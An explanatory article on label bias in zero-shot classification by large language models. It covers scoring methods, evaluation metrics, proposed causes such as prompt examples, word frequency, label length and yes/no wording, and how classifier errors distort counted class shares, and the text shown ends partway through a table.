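# Label bias and shrunken group differences in zero-shot classification by large language models

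## What is a zero-shot classifier, and what does it mean for it to favour a label?

Zero-shot classification means sorting inputs into categories with a language model that gets instructions but no labelled examples of the task. A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. If a user gives it a film review and asks whether the review is positive or negative, its continuation serves as the label. In few-shot prompting, the user also puts a few labelled examples into the prompt. Conventional text classifiers learn from a large collection of documents that people have labelled, and the labelling takes time and money. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, write that language models are appealing because the user only has to describe the categories in words.

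Such a classifier often shows label bias, a tendency to choose one label more than the inputs warrant. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, language models applied the label "hateful" about a fifth as often as human annotators did, and marked sarcasm a quarter as often. They overused the fallback labels "Other" and "neutral" by roughly a quarter.

### Two ways to get a label

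One way is to skip the model's written answer and compare the probabilities it gives to the label words, the words or letters that name the categories. The rule is

argmax p(y | x, C), over all labels y in the set Y

where x is the input and C is the context, meaning everything else in the prompt. "Argmax" picks out the label for which the probability is largest. *System1-Arena* (2026) contains a typical recipe. A first message tells the model that it is a classifier and should reply with a label only. A second gives the input, a question and the options A to D. The prompt stops exactly where the reply would begin, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at that position. For a yes/no question they read "yes" and "no", adding in the capitalised forms. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so it is common to rescale: if "positive" gets 0.52 and "negative"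 0.31, the rescaled figures are 0.63 and 0.37.

Labels longer than one token are harder to score. "Very positive" and "very negative" start with the same token, so the first token's probability cannot distinguish them, and a program has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each label. This puts longer labels at a disadvantage simply because each extra token multiplies the score by another number below one. Many researchers correct for length. Others use a letter to stand for each category, but Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models on five datasets and found that single-token stand-ins lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

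The other way is to let the model write its answer and search the text for a label. Cook and Song look for the longest label first, because a search for "positive" would otherwise also match "very positive". Proboszcz and Cichosz, who had models select medical abstracts for literature reviews, counted any reply containing neither "yes" nor "no" as a "no". At most 0.03% of replies were unrecognisable, so the rule did no harm there. If a model often hedged or refused, the same rule would by itself inflate the number of "no" answers.

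The two methods can give different labels for the same input. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put opinion-survey questions to chat models from 2023 and found that the most probable first letter differed from the written choice in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and in 13% for the largest. This is partly because a chat model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. When the prompt contained a format example ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time with the largest model, while its written answers were spread more evenly. With the newer models in Cook and Song's comparison, the choice of method rarely changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but two methods that are each right 70% of the time can still favour opposite labels.

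A written answer gives only a hard label, a single category without a probability. Proboszcz and Cichosz point out that this leaves no threshold to adjust, so a user cannot decide to call a review positive only when its probability is above 0.7. Often users have no alternative. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that do not return token probabilities, and Proboszcz and Cichosz describe GPT-4.1 as the last OpenAI series to offer them when they wrote. A user can ask the model to state its confidence, but the result is coarse. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values across a whole sentiment dataset and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. A user can also ask the same question several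 times and count the answers. Tests disagree on how well these substitutes tell right answers from wrong ones. In Cook and Song's tests, methods that scored labels from token probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 74 to 77% of the time, against 57 to 66% for stated confidence and repeated sampling. With Qwen3-32B on four datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues found stated confidence slightly ahead, at 66% against 62% for the probability of the label token, while repeated sampling reached 57%.

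### A hundred reviews

Take 100 film reviews. According to the reference labels, the ones a study treats as correct, 50 are positive and 50 negative. The model calls 45 of the positive reviews positive, and 25 of the negative ones as well. A confusion matrix sets this out:

| | Model: positive | Model: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Truly negative | 25 | 25 | 50 |
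| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The true positive rate (tpr, also called recall) is the share of positive reviews that the model labels positive, here 45/50, or 0.9. The false positive rate (fpr) is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive, here 25/50, or 0.5. Prevalence, the true share of positive reviews, is 50%, but the model labels 70% of all reviews positive.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here (45 + 25)/100 = 0.70. Balanced accuracy is the average of each class's recall, the share of its items that are labelled correctly. Here it is (0.9 + 0.5)/2, which is also 0.70 because the classes are the same size. Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the items the model assigns to that class that belong there. F1 is 2 × 45/(70 + 50) = 0.75 for the positive class and 2 × 25/(30 + 50) = 0.625 for the negative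 class, so macro-F1 is 0.69. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that a second formula is also called macro-F1. It averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, which gives 0.72 here, and the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5.

Many users care less about any single review than about totals and differences between groups. Kotte (2026) found in *Two Wrongs, No Right* that a model can get the total exactly right (43.0% hate speech) while missing 31.6% of hateful tweets and flagging 23.9% of harmless ones. Classification errors also distort differences between groups. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that when both groups have the same error rates, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (tpr − fpr), where tpr is the true positive rate and fpr is the false positive rate.

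Accuracy does little to reveal any of this when one class is common. If the same model, with a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.5, classifies 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, it gets 81 + 5 = 86 right. Its accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.86, although the model has not improved and still mislabels half the negative reviews. A program that printed "positive" every time would score 0.90. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.70 for the model and is 0.50 for the program.

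Collot and colleagues give a real example of two automated judges that look for rule violations in 1,000 items, of which 8.3% are violations. The first judge has an accuracy of 0.90, catches 57% of the violations and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless items. The second has an accuracy of 0.85, catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless items. The first judge misses more violations but scores higher on both accuracy and macro-F1, even though macro-F1 gives rare classes equal weight. Balanced accuracy is higher for the second judge, at 0.81 against 0.75. A judge that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of about 0.92, higher than either.

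### What label bias is not

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, describe label bias as a model's tendency to assign higher probability to certain answers regardless of the input. Labelling 70% of reviews positive is therefore no sign of bias if 70% of them are positive. Unequal error rates don't prove that a model prefers a particular word either, because negative reviews may be full of irony and harder to recognise, whatever the category is called. A confusion matrix alone cannot show whether the errors come from a preference for the word or from the difficulty of the reviews.

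Poor probability calibration is a different fault. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The paper's main measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Current language models tend to be overconfident. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study.

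A model can favour a label and still be well calibrated, or be poorly calibrated without favouring a label. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) note in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that a classifier which ignores its input and always outputs the prevalence is perfectly calibrated. If 60% of reviews are positive, it gives every review a 0.6 chance of being positive, so choosing the more likely label each time marks them all as positive. A model that correctly labels 70% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones, but is 99% confident every time, is poorly calibrated but doesn't favour either label.

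The word "calibration" unfortunately refers to repairs for both faults. Probability calibration adjusts probabilities so that events given 30% happen about 30% of the time. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single constant. That can bring a 0.99 down to 0.7, but the leading label stays in the lead, so not one hard label changes. Label-bias calibration is meant to change hard labels. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 even when the review is blank. A real review then gets 0.55 and 0.45. Divide each figure by its blank-review baseline and the results are 0.79 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative", so the label flips. (Whether this makes the labels more accurate is an empirical matter, and Reif and Schwartz found cases where it made both bias and performance worse.)

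Unequal treatment of demographic groups is a third, separate issue. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines a criterion called equalized odds, which requires the same tpr and the same fpr in every group. If the model in the example has a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.5 for reviews by women and for reviews by men, it meets this criterion but overcounts positive reviews in both groups. A model can also violate equalized odds and still get the overall total right. If the tpr and fpr are 0.9 and 0.5 for women but 0.5 and 0.1 for men, and there are equal numbers of each kind of review from each group, the model is right about 70% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones overall. It labels 50% of all reviews positive, which is the correct total, because its lean towards "positive" for women and its lean towards "negative" for men cancel out.

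### Measuring the preference directly

Reif and Schwartz propose two measures, one for the probabilities and one for the resulting labels. The first is BiasScore:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − 1/K|

Here K is the number of labels and p̄(y) is the average probability that the model gives to label y. This average is computed separately for the inputs of each true class, and the results are then averaged so that each class counts equally. Otherwise, a good model would look biased on a collection with 90 positive reviews out of 100. Suppose the model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.80 on positive reviews and 0.52 on negative ones. Then p̄ is 0.66 for "positive" and 0.34 for "negative", and BiasScore is ½(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.16. With two labels, BiasScore ranges from 0 to 0.5.

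The second measure, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD), needs only hard labels:

RSD = √( (1/K) Σ (acc_y − acc)² ) / acc

where acc_y is the accuracy on inputs whose true class is y, and acc is the accuracy on the whole dataset. In the example the class accuracies are 0.9 and 0.5, each of them 0.2 away from the overall 0.7, so RSD is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A model that always answered "positive" would score 1. RSD does share one weakness with accuracy, since acc depends on the class mix. With 10 positive reviews and 90 negative ones, the same model has an accuracy of 0.54 and an RSD of 0.47, so values from datasets with different mixes are hard to compare.

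A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 and "negative" 0.45 on every review, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it labels every review "positive" and its RSD is 1. If it instead gives "positive" 0.95 on every positive review and 0.40 on every negative one, it labels every review correctly and its RSD is 0, but its BiasScore is 0.175. Reif and Schwartz regard the second case as a hidden bias that could produce wrong labels on harder inputs.

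This happens with real models too. Reif and Schwartz ran Llama 2 7B on 279 tasks with eight labelled examples in the prompt, using five different sets of examples per task. When they picked the set with the lowest BiasScore for each task, the average BiasScore was 0.024, close to perfect, but RSD was 0.755, slightly worse than the 0.69 average across all the sets. They recommend reporting both measures.

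BiasScore as defined cannot be computed when a service returns no probabilities, and some researchers use the frequencies of the labels instead. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) does this for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions that models write, and leaves out the factor of ½, so its values are twice as high. An even spread is a sensible target for answer positions but may not be for film reviews. If 70% of the reviews really are positive, a flawless classifier scores 0.4 on this version.

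## Where does the preference for a label come from?

A classifier chooses its label by the probability p(y | x, C), and a preference for a label can come from the label word itself (y), the kind of text being classified (x), or the rest of the prompt (C). *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts label biases into these three types.

Researchers have proposed more specific causes under each of these headings, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. For some, they changed only the suspected cause and saw the model's labels change. For others, they have found only that the preference correlates with another factor, such as how common a word is.

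### Examples in the prompt, and common words

The oldest accounts concern GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had it classify film reviews with four labelled examples in the prompt, and found that reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%. They attributed this partly to majority-label bias, which favours the most frequent label among the examples, and recency bias, which favours labels near the end of the prompt. They then varied the mix and order of the examples and counted how often a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered "positive" on a balanced set of reviews. After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were negative, so recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. Because only the examples had changed, this is good evidence that they caused the shift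 in answers.

Neither bias can explain a preference in zero-shot classification, since both depend on labelled examples. To explain such a preference, Zhao and colleagues proposed common-token bias, a pull towards words that are frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics without examples, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common among the texts. Across the topics, the correlation between how common a label word is and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67.

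That is much weaker evidence. With only 14 labels, a rough 95% interval around the correlation runs from 0.2 to 0.9. The word counts came from Google Ngrams, a record of word use, rather than GPT-3's training text. A common word may also name a broad topic that more of the texts could plausibly fit, in which case its frequency would not be what causes the model to prefer it.

A study led by a different Zhao shows that frequency can't be the only factor. Zhao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Language Model Bias for Text Classification in True Zero-Shot Learning*, used RoBERTa-large, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, to sort 7,600 news articles into four equally common topics. When the prompt was "A ___ news:" followed by the article, the model filled the blank with "business" 3,705 times and with "politics" 392 times. When the article came first and the prompt ended "This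 topic is about ___", the favourite was "technology", with 2,941 articles, and "business" dropped to 1,232. The label words were exactly as common in the training text both times. ("Business news" is a stock phrase and "politics news" isn't, which may explain a good part of the first result.)

### Several wordings of one answer

A model also gives some probability to answers that are not on the list of labels. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argue that this penalises answers with many synonyms. Their example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a correct answer that is not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. In the same way, GPT-3 rated "USA" above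 "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

The test of this idea used questions about causes and effects, which can be turned around. In the original version, the model reads "The bar closed because" and scores two continuations, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, it reads either "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so" and scores "the bar closed" after each. Because the flipped version has only one wording to score, different wordings can't compete for probability. In one case, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, although the meaning hardly changed. In the flipped version, the log probability was about −12 with either time.

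This shows that wording affects the score, but it is less clear whether this effect explains many wrong answers. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability scoring does worse than their corrected score, but in their results flipping the questions did not reliably help plain scoring. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, flipping raised accuracy in four, made no difference in one and lowered it in three, including the largest, where accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%.

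Competition cannot change the prediction if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out. If "positive" gets 0.52 and "negative" 0.31, as in the earlier example, 0.17 is left for other words. Even if all those words were synonyms of "negative", adding their probability would bring it only to 0.48, still below 0.52. Competition is therefore a more serious worry for long, descriptive answers than for a prompt that asks for "yes" or "no" and nearly always gets one of them.

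### The vocabulary of the subject

The texts themselves can tilt a classifier towards one label, even when they contain no real evidence for it. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and give the example of a model that classifies patients as sick or healthy from medical descriptions. Medical language mostly appears in texts about illness, so even the ordinary vocabulary of a medical record might push the model towards "sick".

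They tested this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a collection of tweets of which about half are hateful. They fed it random English words in place of a tweet, and it showed no preference between "neutral" and "hate". When they drew the random words from the tweets instead, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Their measure of the bias compares the two conditions:

bias = ½ Σ |p(y | random English words) − p(y | random words from the dataset)|

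If the first condition gives each of the two labels 0.5, the bias here is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 from that starting point.

Fei and colleagues then divided 24 datasets into three equal groups by the size of this bias. In the group with the largest bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, whichever examples the prompt contained. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did no better on three such datasets than much smaller versions. More examples didn't help either, as GPT-3's macro-F1 on three sets of tweets was 51.5 without examples and 48.0 with sixteen.

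The experiment changed only the source of the words, so the vocabulary clearly affects the probabilities. But it is debatable how much of the 0.95 is bias, because a jumble of words from a collection that is half hateful will often contain a slur, and a person might reasonably call such a jumble hateful too. The test also does not show why GPT-J connects these words with "hate". It plausibly learned the association from its training text, but Fei and colleagues did not test this.

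### Length and position

Multiplying the probabilities of a label's tokens puts long labels at a disadvantage, and the obvious correction introduces a new bias. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B sort Yahoo questions into ten topics without examples. With plain multiplication, the model heavily overused short labels such as "Health" and "Sports". When they corrected for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, it began to overuse "Business & Finance".

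Scoring labels by the geometric mean of their token probabilities can favor longer labels because the later tokens of a familiar phrase are easy to predict. Suppose "Health" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and "Business & Finance" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.95. The product for the longer label is 0.068, so "Health" scores higher. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.068, or about 0.41, so "Business & Finance" scores higher under that rule, even though its first token is less probable than "Health". The model and the questions were the same under both rules, so the scoring rule is a proven cause of this particular skew.

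When the prompt lists the options, their position may also create a preference. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, describe positional bias as a well-studied effect in which predictions depend on the order of the options and not on their meaning. When letters stand for the categories, position and label word are easily confused, since option C is both third in the list and called "C". A researcher who always lists the options in the same order cannot tell a preference for third place from a preference for the letter. Shuffling the categories does not separate the two if the letters stay in alphabetical order, so the researcher has to move the letters as well.

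### Changing only the label words

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (October 2026), Guo and Yuan isolate the label word better than earlier work did. They kept the texts, the prompt and the order of the examples fixed and changed only the pair of label words. Some of the 20 pairs were natural, such as "positive" and "negative". Others were unrelated to the task, so the examples might label good film reviews "wet" and bad ones "dry". They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, write from left to right like most language models. The other three are diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over several rounds.

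Label collapse occurs when a model gives nearly every input the same label, defined here as one label making up at least 80% of the answers on a balanced set, with accuracy close to chance. Whether models collapsed depended heavily on the label words. With "circle" and "square", the models collapsed towards "circle" in 170 of 172 test conditions. With "strong" and "weak", all five models worked properly. Most pairs made some models collapse but not others. With eight examples in the prompt, Llama 3 labelled 99% of reviews "rich" when the alternative was "poor", while Qwen3.5 split them evenly between the two labels.

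The words clearly matter, then. To find out whether the models favoured one of them from the start, Guo and Yuan removed all the examples and computed what they call separation:

separation = log [ p(first label word | x) / p(second label word | x) ]

The zero-shot lean is positive if the model favours the first word and negative if it favours the second. Among the 45 combinations of model and word pair that collapsed, the lean and the collapse were in the same direction in 33, or 73%. Where the lean was strong, they matched in 24 of 29. With the input removed, leaving just the word "Answer:", they matched about as often, in 28 of 37.

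Word frequency was a much worse predictor of which label the models collapsed towards. In 14 of the collapsed cases, one label word was at least two and a half times as common as the other, and the models collapsed towards the more common word in 7 of them, no better than chance. For three further word pairs, the model leaned towards the less common word after a bare "Answer:" in 7 of 9 collapsed cases. For example, four of the five models collapsed towards "old" and away from "new".

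This is evidence against frequency as a general explanation. The fourteen cases are too few, and share too many words and models, to rule out a moderate effect. But the correlation that Zhao and colleagues found among 14 topic names in GPT-3 does not predict which of two labels a newer model will favour. One reason may be that the classifier depends on how likely a word is after "Answer:", which can differ from how common the word is in general. The model has the preference before it is given any example, but the cause is unknown.

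A model's preference without examples also doesn't fully predict its preference with them. One of the diffusion models, iLLaDA, leaned slightly towards "safe" without examples but labelled everything "unsafe" once it had four or more. When the labels were "positive" and "negative", iLLaDA and a related model, LLaDA, had almost the same preference for "positive" without examples (0.70 and 0.77). Adding examples to the prompt removed this preference in iLLaDA but not in LLaDA.

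The study also casts doubt on two other explanations. Collapse does not require labels of different lengths, because it also occurred with "new" and "old", which are one token each in all five models. The recency bias seen in GPT-3 does not hold consistently in these models either. When the examples alternated between the two labels, an odd number of examples made the first label both the last one shown and the more frequent one. On several word pairs, the models then used that label less.

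Guo and Yuan measured collapse only with examples in the prompt, which limits how far their result applies to zero-shot classification. Without examples, the models' written answers hardly ever contained either label word. The zero-shot preference for a label therefore appears in the models' probabilities, and it causes classification errors only if the user reads the labels off those probabilities.

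### Yes-or-no questions

"Yes" and "no" express agreement and rejection as well as standing for categories, so it is hard to tell why a model answers "no" too often. It might favour the word itself, the act of rejecting whatever the question proposes, or the category that "no" represents.

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 213 news headlines and asked each model to judge them in the role of a survey respondent with a given profile. In one version the model rated the headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive). In the others it had to choose between two answers, and the meaning of the answers varied:

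| Form of the question | Share of headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6, split at the midpoint | 39.9% |
| "K" or "L", with the meanings swapped half the time | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" (yes = positive) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" (no = positive) | 59.3% |

Reversing the question changed the share of headlines labelled positive by 36 percentage points. Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these answers and estimated the preference for "Yes" at −1.320 log-odds (95% interval −2.160 to −0.465), where a negative value means a preference for "No". A shift of that size would lower an even chance of answering "Yes" to about 21%. They also estimated a separate tilt towards calling headlines negative at −0.885 (−1.735 to −0.023), which fits the low figure for the neutral letters K and L.

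The preference for "No" showed up almost entirely with the question "Is this headline negative?", which made a large difference compared with the neutral letters. Asking "Is this headline positive?" made hardly any. Label bias need not explain all of this, because many headlines are neither positive nor negative. "No" is then a natural reply to both questions, even though under the prompt's instructions a "no" to the negative question counted as positive.

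A second experiment in the same study found no clear preference for an answer word. Lu and colleagues had the models judge 210 statements on subjects such as abortion and the date of Thanksgiving. The models supported 74.5% of the statements on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. Support was also lower than on the scale when "1" meant support (65.7%) and when "0" did (58.7%), so the models rejected more statements regardless of which symbol meant rejection.

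In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models show acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. The study asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, questions about legal texts. A neutral version asked, for instance, whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" On the seven English tasks, switching from the neutral version to the plain yes/no question increased the number of answers rejecting the first option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Braun concluded that the models favour "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

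The published counts fit a tendency to reject the first option better than a preference for the word "no". GPT-4o rejected the first option in 1,265 of 3,394 English questions when the wording was neutral, in 2,145 when asked the plain yes/no question, in 1,977 when asked whether it agreed, and in 1,918 when asked whether it disagreed, where rejecting the option takes a "yes". The other four models also rejected the first option more often under each of the three yes/no wordings than under the neutral one. In the disagreement version, answering "no" amounts to choosing the first option, and every model answered "no" less often than it had chosen the first option under the neutral wording. Braun finds a preference for "no" in this version by comparing the "no" answers with how often the model had chosen the second option under the neutral wording.

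So the models seem to lean towards rejecting the proposal, much as they did with the value statements, rather than towards a particular word. Position may also have contributed, because the option that later became "yes" was always listed first in the neutral version. A preference for the first option would have inflated that option's share of the answers there.

The pattern did not hold in German or Polish. The plain yes/no question changed the number of such rejections by between −24% and +220% in German, and by between −29% and +536% in Polish. This may have little to do with language, because there was only one German task and one Polish task, compared with seven English ones.

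Newer tests make a universal preference for "no" very unlikely. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models simple inferences about probability. One item gives the premise that Savir is probably going to be at a party, followed by the question "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" The right answer is yes, or no if the question begins "Is it false that" instead. They measured bias as accuracy on questions where "Yes" is correct minus accuracy on questions where "No" is correct. A model that always answers "Yes" scores +1, one that always answers "No" scores −1, and random guessing gives 0.

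By this measure, 15 of the models leaned towards "Yes" and 14 towards "No". The direction varied even within a family. In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, the bias was +0.84 for the smallest model, −0.57 for the one with 4 billion parameters, +0.28 for the one with 8 billion and −0.39 for the one with 14 billion. Here is a selection in percentage points, with a last column worked out from the published accuracies for the questions without a negation:

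| Model | Accuracy when "Yes" is correct | Accuracy when "No" is correct | Difference | Difference without negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94 | 10 | +84 | +97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95 | 22 | +73 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | +10 | +35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67 | 87 | −20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 82 | −25 | +2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46 | 80 | −34 | −22 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 29 | 89 | −60 | −50 |

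The last column matters because difficulty with negation can look like a preference for an answer. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B were about equally accurate whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". They seem to favour "No" because they did poorly on negated questions about invalid inferences, where the correct answer is "Yes". Opus got only 25% of these right. Some of these questions are awkward for people too, because "Does it not follow that…?" can be a request for agreement. The 29 models together got only 29% of questions in that form right. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen model favour one answer with or without negation.

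Several of these models can reason step by step before they answer. Hasan and colleagues switched that off wherever they could, and set OpenAI's gpt-oss models to their lowest level of reasoning. The results show that such models can still strongly prefer one label when they answer with little or no reasoning, which is how many people use them for cheap bulk classification. The results don't show whether the preference remains when the models reason more fully.

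### When there are many labels

When a model has more labels to choose from, it may use only a few of them. The October 2026 authorship study by Habib and colleagues is an extreme case. It asked three open models which of 3, 5, 10 or 15 candidates had written each blog post. The models received only an identifier for each candidate and no writing sample, so the labels carried no information.

Accuracy fell as the list of candidates grew. The best model, Gemma 2 9B, went from 43% with three candidates to 8% with fifteen, where guessing would give 33% and 7%. When the models had no basis for choosing, they tended to favour certain candidates. Each candidate had written ten of the posts, so even guessing would have named each about equally often. Mixtral 8x7B's answers were fairly spread out with three candidates, but with fifteen, most went to a small subset, and several candidates got few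 or none. In the ten-candidate test, Mixtral clearly favoured one candidate, Gemma favoured a small group, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly used more than a few names.

Habib and colleagues show this concentration in confusion matrices but don't summarise it in a single number, so it is hard to say how fast it grows. The cause is also unclear. They varied the number of candidates but not their order, so some candidates may be chosen more often because of their place in the list or because of the identifier itself. The texts also changed, because each added candidate came with ten new posts.

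Guo and Yuan found something similar when they extended their experiment to news articles with four topics. With label words unrelated to the news, such as four colours or four animals, the models gave at least 70% of the articles the same label in 219 of 480 conditions. The label a model collapsed to was also harder to predict than with two labels. It matched the word the model favoured without examples in 33% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

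### Looking inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the preference inside the network. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens reads off a provisional answer after each one. Guo and Yuan found that, with eight examples in the prompt, the gap between the two label words in Llama 3 stayed near zero through the middle layers and widened only in the last few. In LLaDA, the gap was already large for some word pairs before the first layer, which suggests that the preference was built into the model's representation of the words.

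These observations don't show whether changing those layers would change the answers. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) took up this question with Llama 3 8B in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*. They used tasks in which the model tends to give a common answer instead of the right one. When counting a row of identical letters, the model did well if the answer was a multiple of ten but got most other numbers wrong every time. When decoding a word by shifting each letter, it worked out the letters of "infidel" correctly but then wrote "infield".

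Zhang and colleagues found that only some layers reflected how likely an answer was beforehand. They retrained individual layers on a set of practice problems and tested the model on problems whose answers had not appeared in that set. Accuracy rose sharply, and the remaining errors no longer depended on how common the answer was. Just adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt also helped on some tasks. In these cases the model evidently had the information it needed, but its preference for common answers interfered. The same may be true when models classify sentiment or hate speech, but that is a guess, because none of the tasks involved sorting texts into categories.

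Experiments have shown that the examples in the prompt, the wording around the label, the vocabulary of the input, the scoring rule and the choice of label words can each shift a classifier's answers. The claim that a model favours a label because the word was common in its training text still rests on correlations, and the most recent correlation does not support it. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in how often a label word occurred in their training text, and none of these researchers trained such a pair.

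## Does the classifier miss the minority class or overcount it?

A classifier's preference for one label changes how many inputs it assigns to each category. Sometimes it undercounts the minority class, the less common category. It can also report far too many cases of that class, even while missing many of the real ones.

### The reported share

If π is a category's prevalence, correct detections make up tpr × π of all inputs and false alarms make up fpr × (1 − π). Together they give the share that the classifier reports:

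reported share = tpr × π + fpr × (1 − π)

A hate-speech classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 would miss a fifth of hateful posts, but it could still overcount them. If 5% of posts are hateful, it would label 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135, or 13.5%, as hateful, nearly three times the true share. If 60% are hateful, it would label 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52%, as hateful, which is too low.

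Somewhere in between, the total comes out right. To find that break-even prevalence, π*, set the reported share equal to π and solve:

tpr × π + fpr × (1 − π) = π

fpr = π × (fpr + 1 − tpr)

π* = fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr)

Here π* is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The classifier overcounts any category rarer than that and undercounts any category more common. At the break-even prevalence, false alarms and misses are equal in number and cancel out. This is why the model in Kotte's test got the total number of hateful tweets exactly right. Its error rates put the break-even prevalence at 0.239/(0.239 + 0.316), or 43%, which happened to be the true share. If 10% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have led it to label 28% as hateful.

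Precision and recall also show whether a classifier undercounts or overcounts a class, because recall divided by precision equals the reported number of cases divided by the true number. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, use the gap between precision and recall to find categories that a model overuses or underuses. When Llama 3.3 70B classified news reports of political violence in Pakistan, its precision for government attacks on civilians was 0.85 and its recall was 0.46, so it reported about 54% as many such attacks as the test sample contained.

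### Learning styles

A study from October 2026 shows a minority class almost disappearing. Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, had 153 undergraduates discuss an open-ended problem with a chatbot for at least ten turns. The students also filled in a questionnaire about how they prefer to learn, and their answers supplied the reference labels on three dimensions. Sensing learners like concrete facts, while Intuitive learners like ideas and abstractions. Sequential learners go step by step, while Global learners want the whole picture first. Active learners try things out, while Reflective learners think them through. (Zamanifard and colleagues don't claim that these are fixed traits.)

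GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both well behind the best models by then, assigned each dialogue one label per dimension, first without examples and then with 60 labelled examples from other students. The table shows how many students with the less common style each model identified. The reported shares are calculated from the published counts.

| Less common style | Model | Found, zero-shot | Reported share | Found, 60 examples | Reported share |
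|---|---|---|---|---|---|
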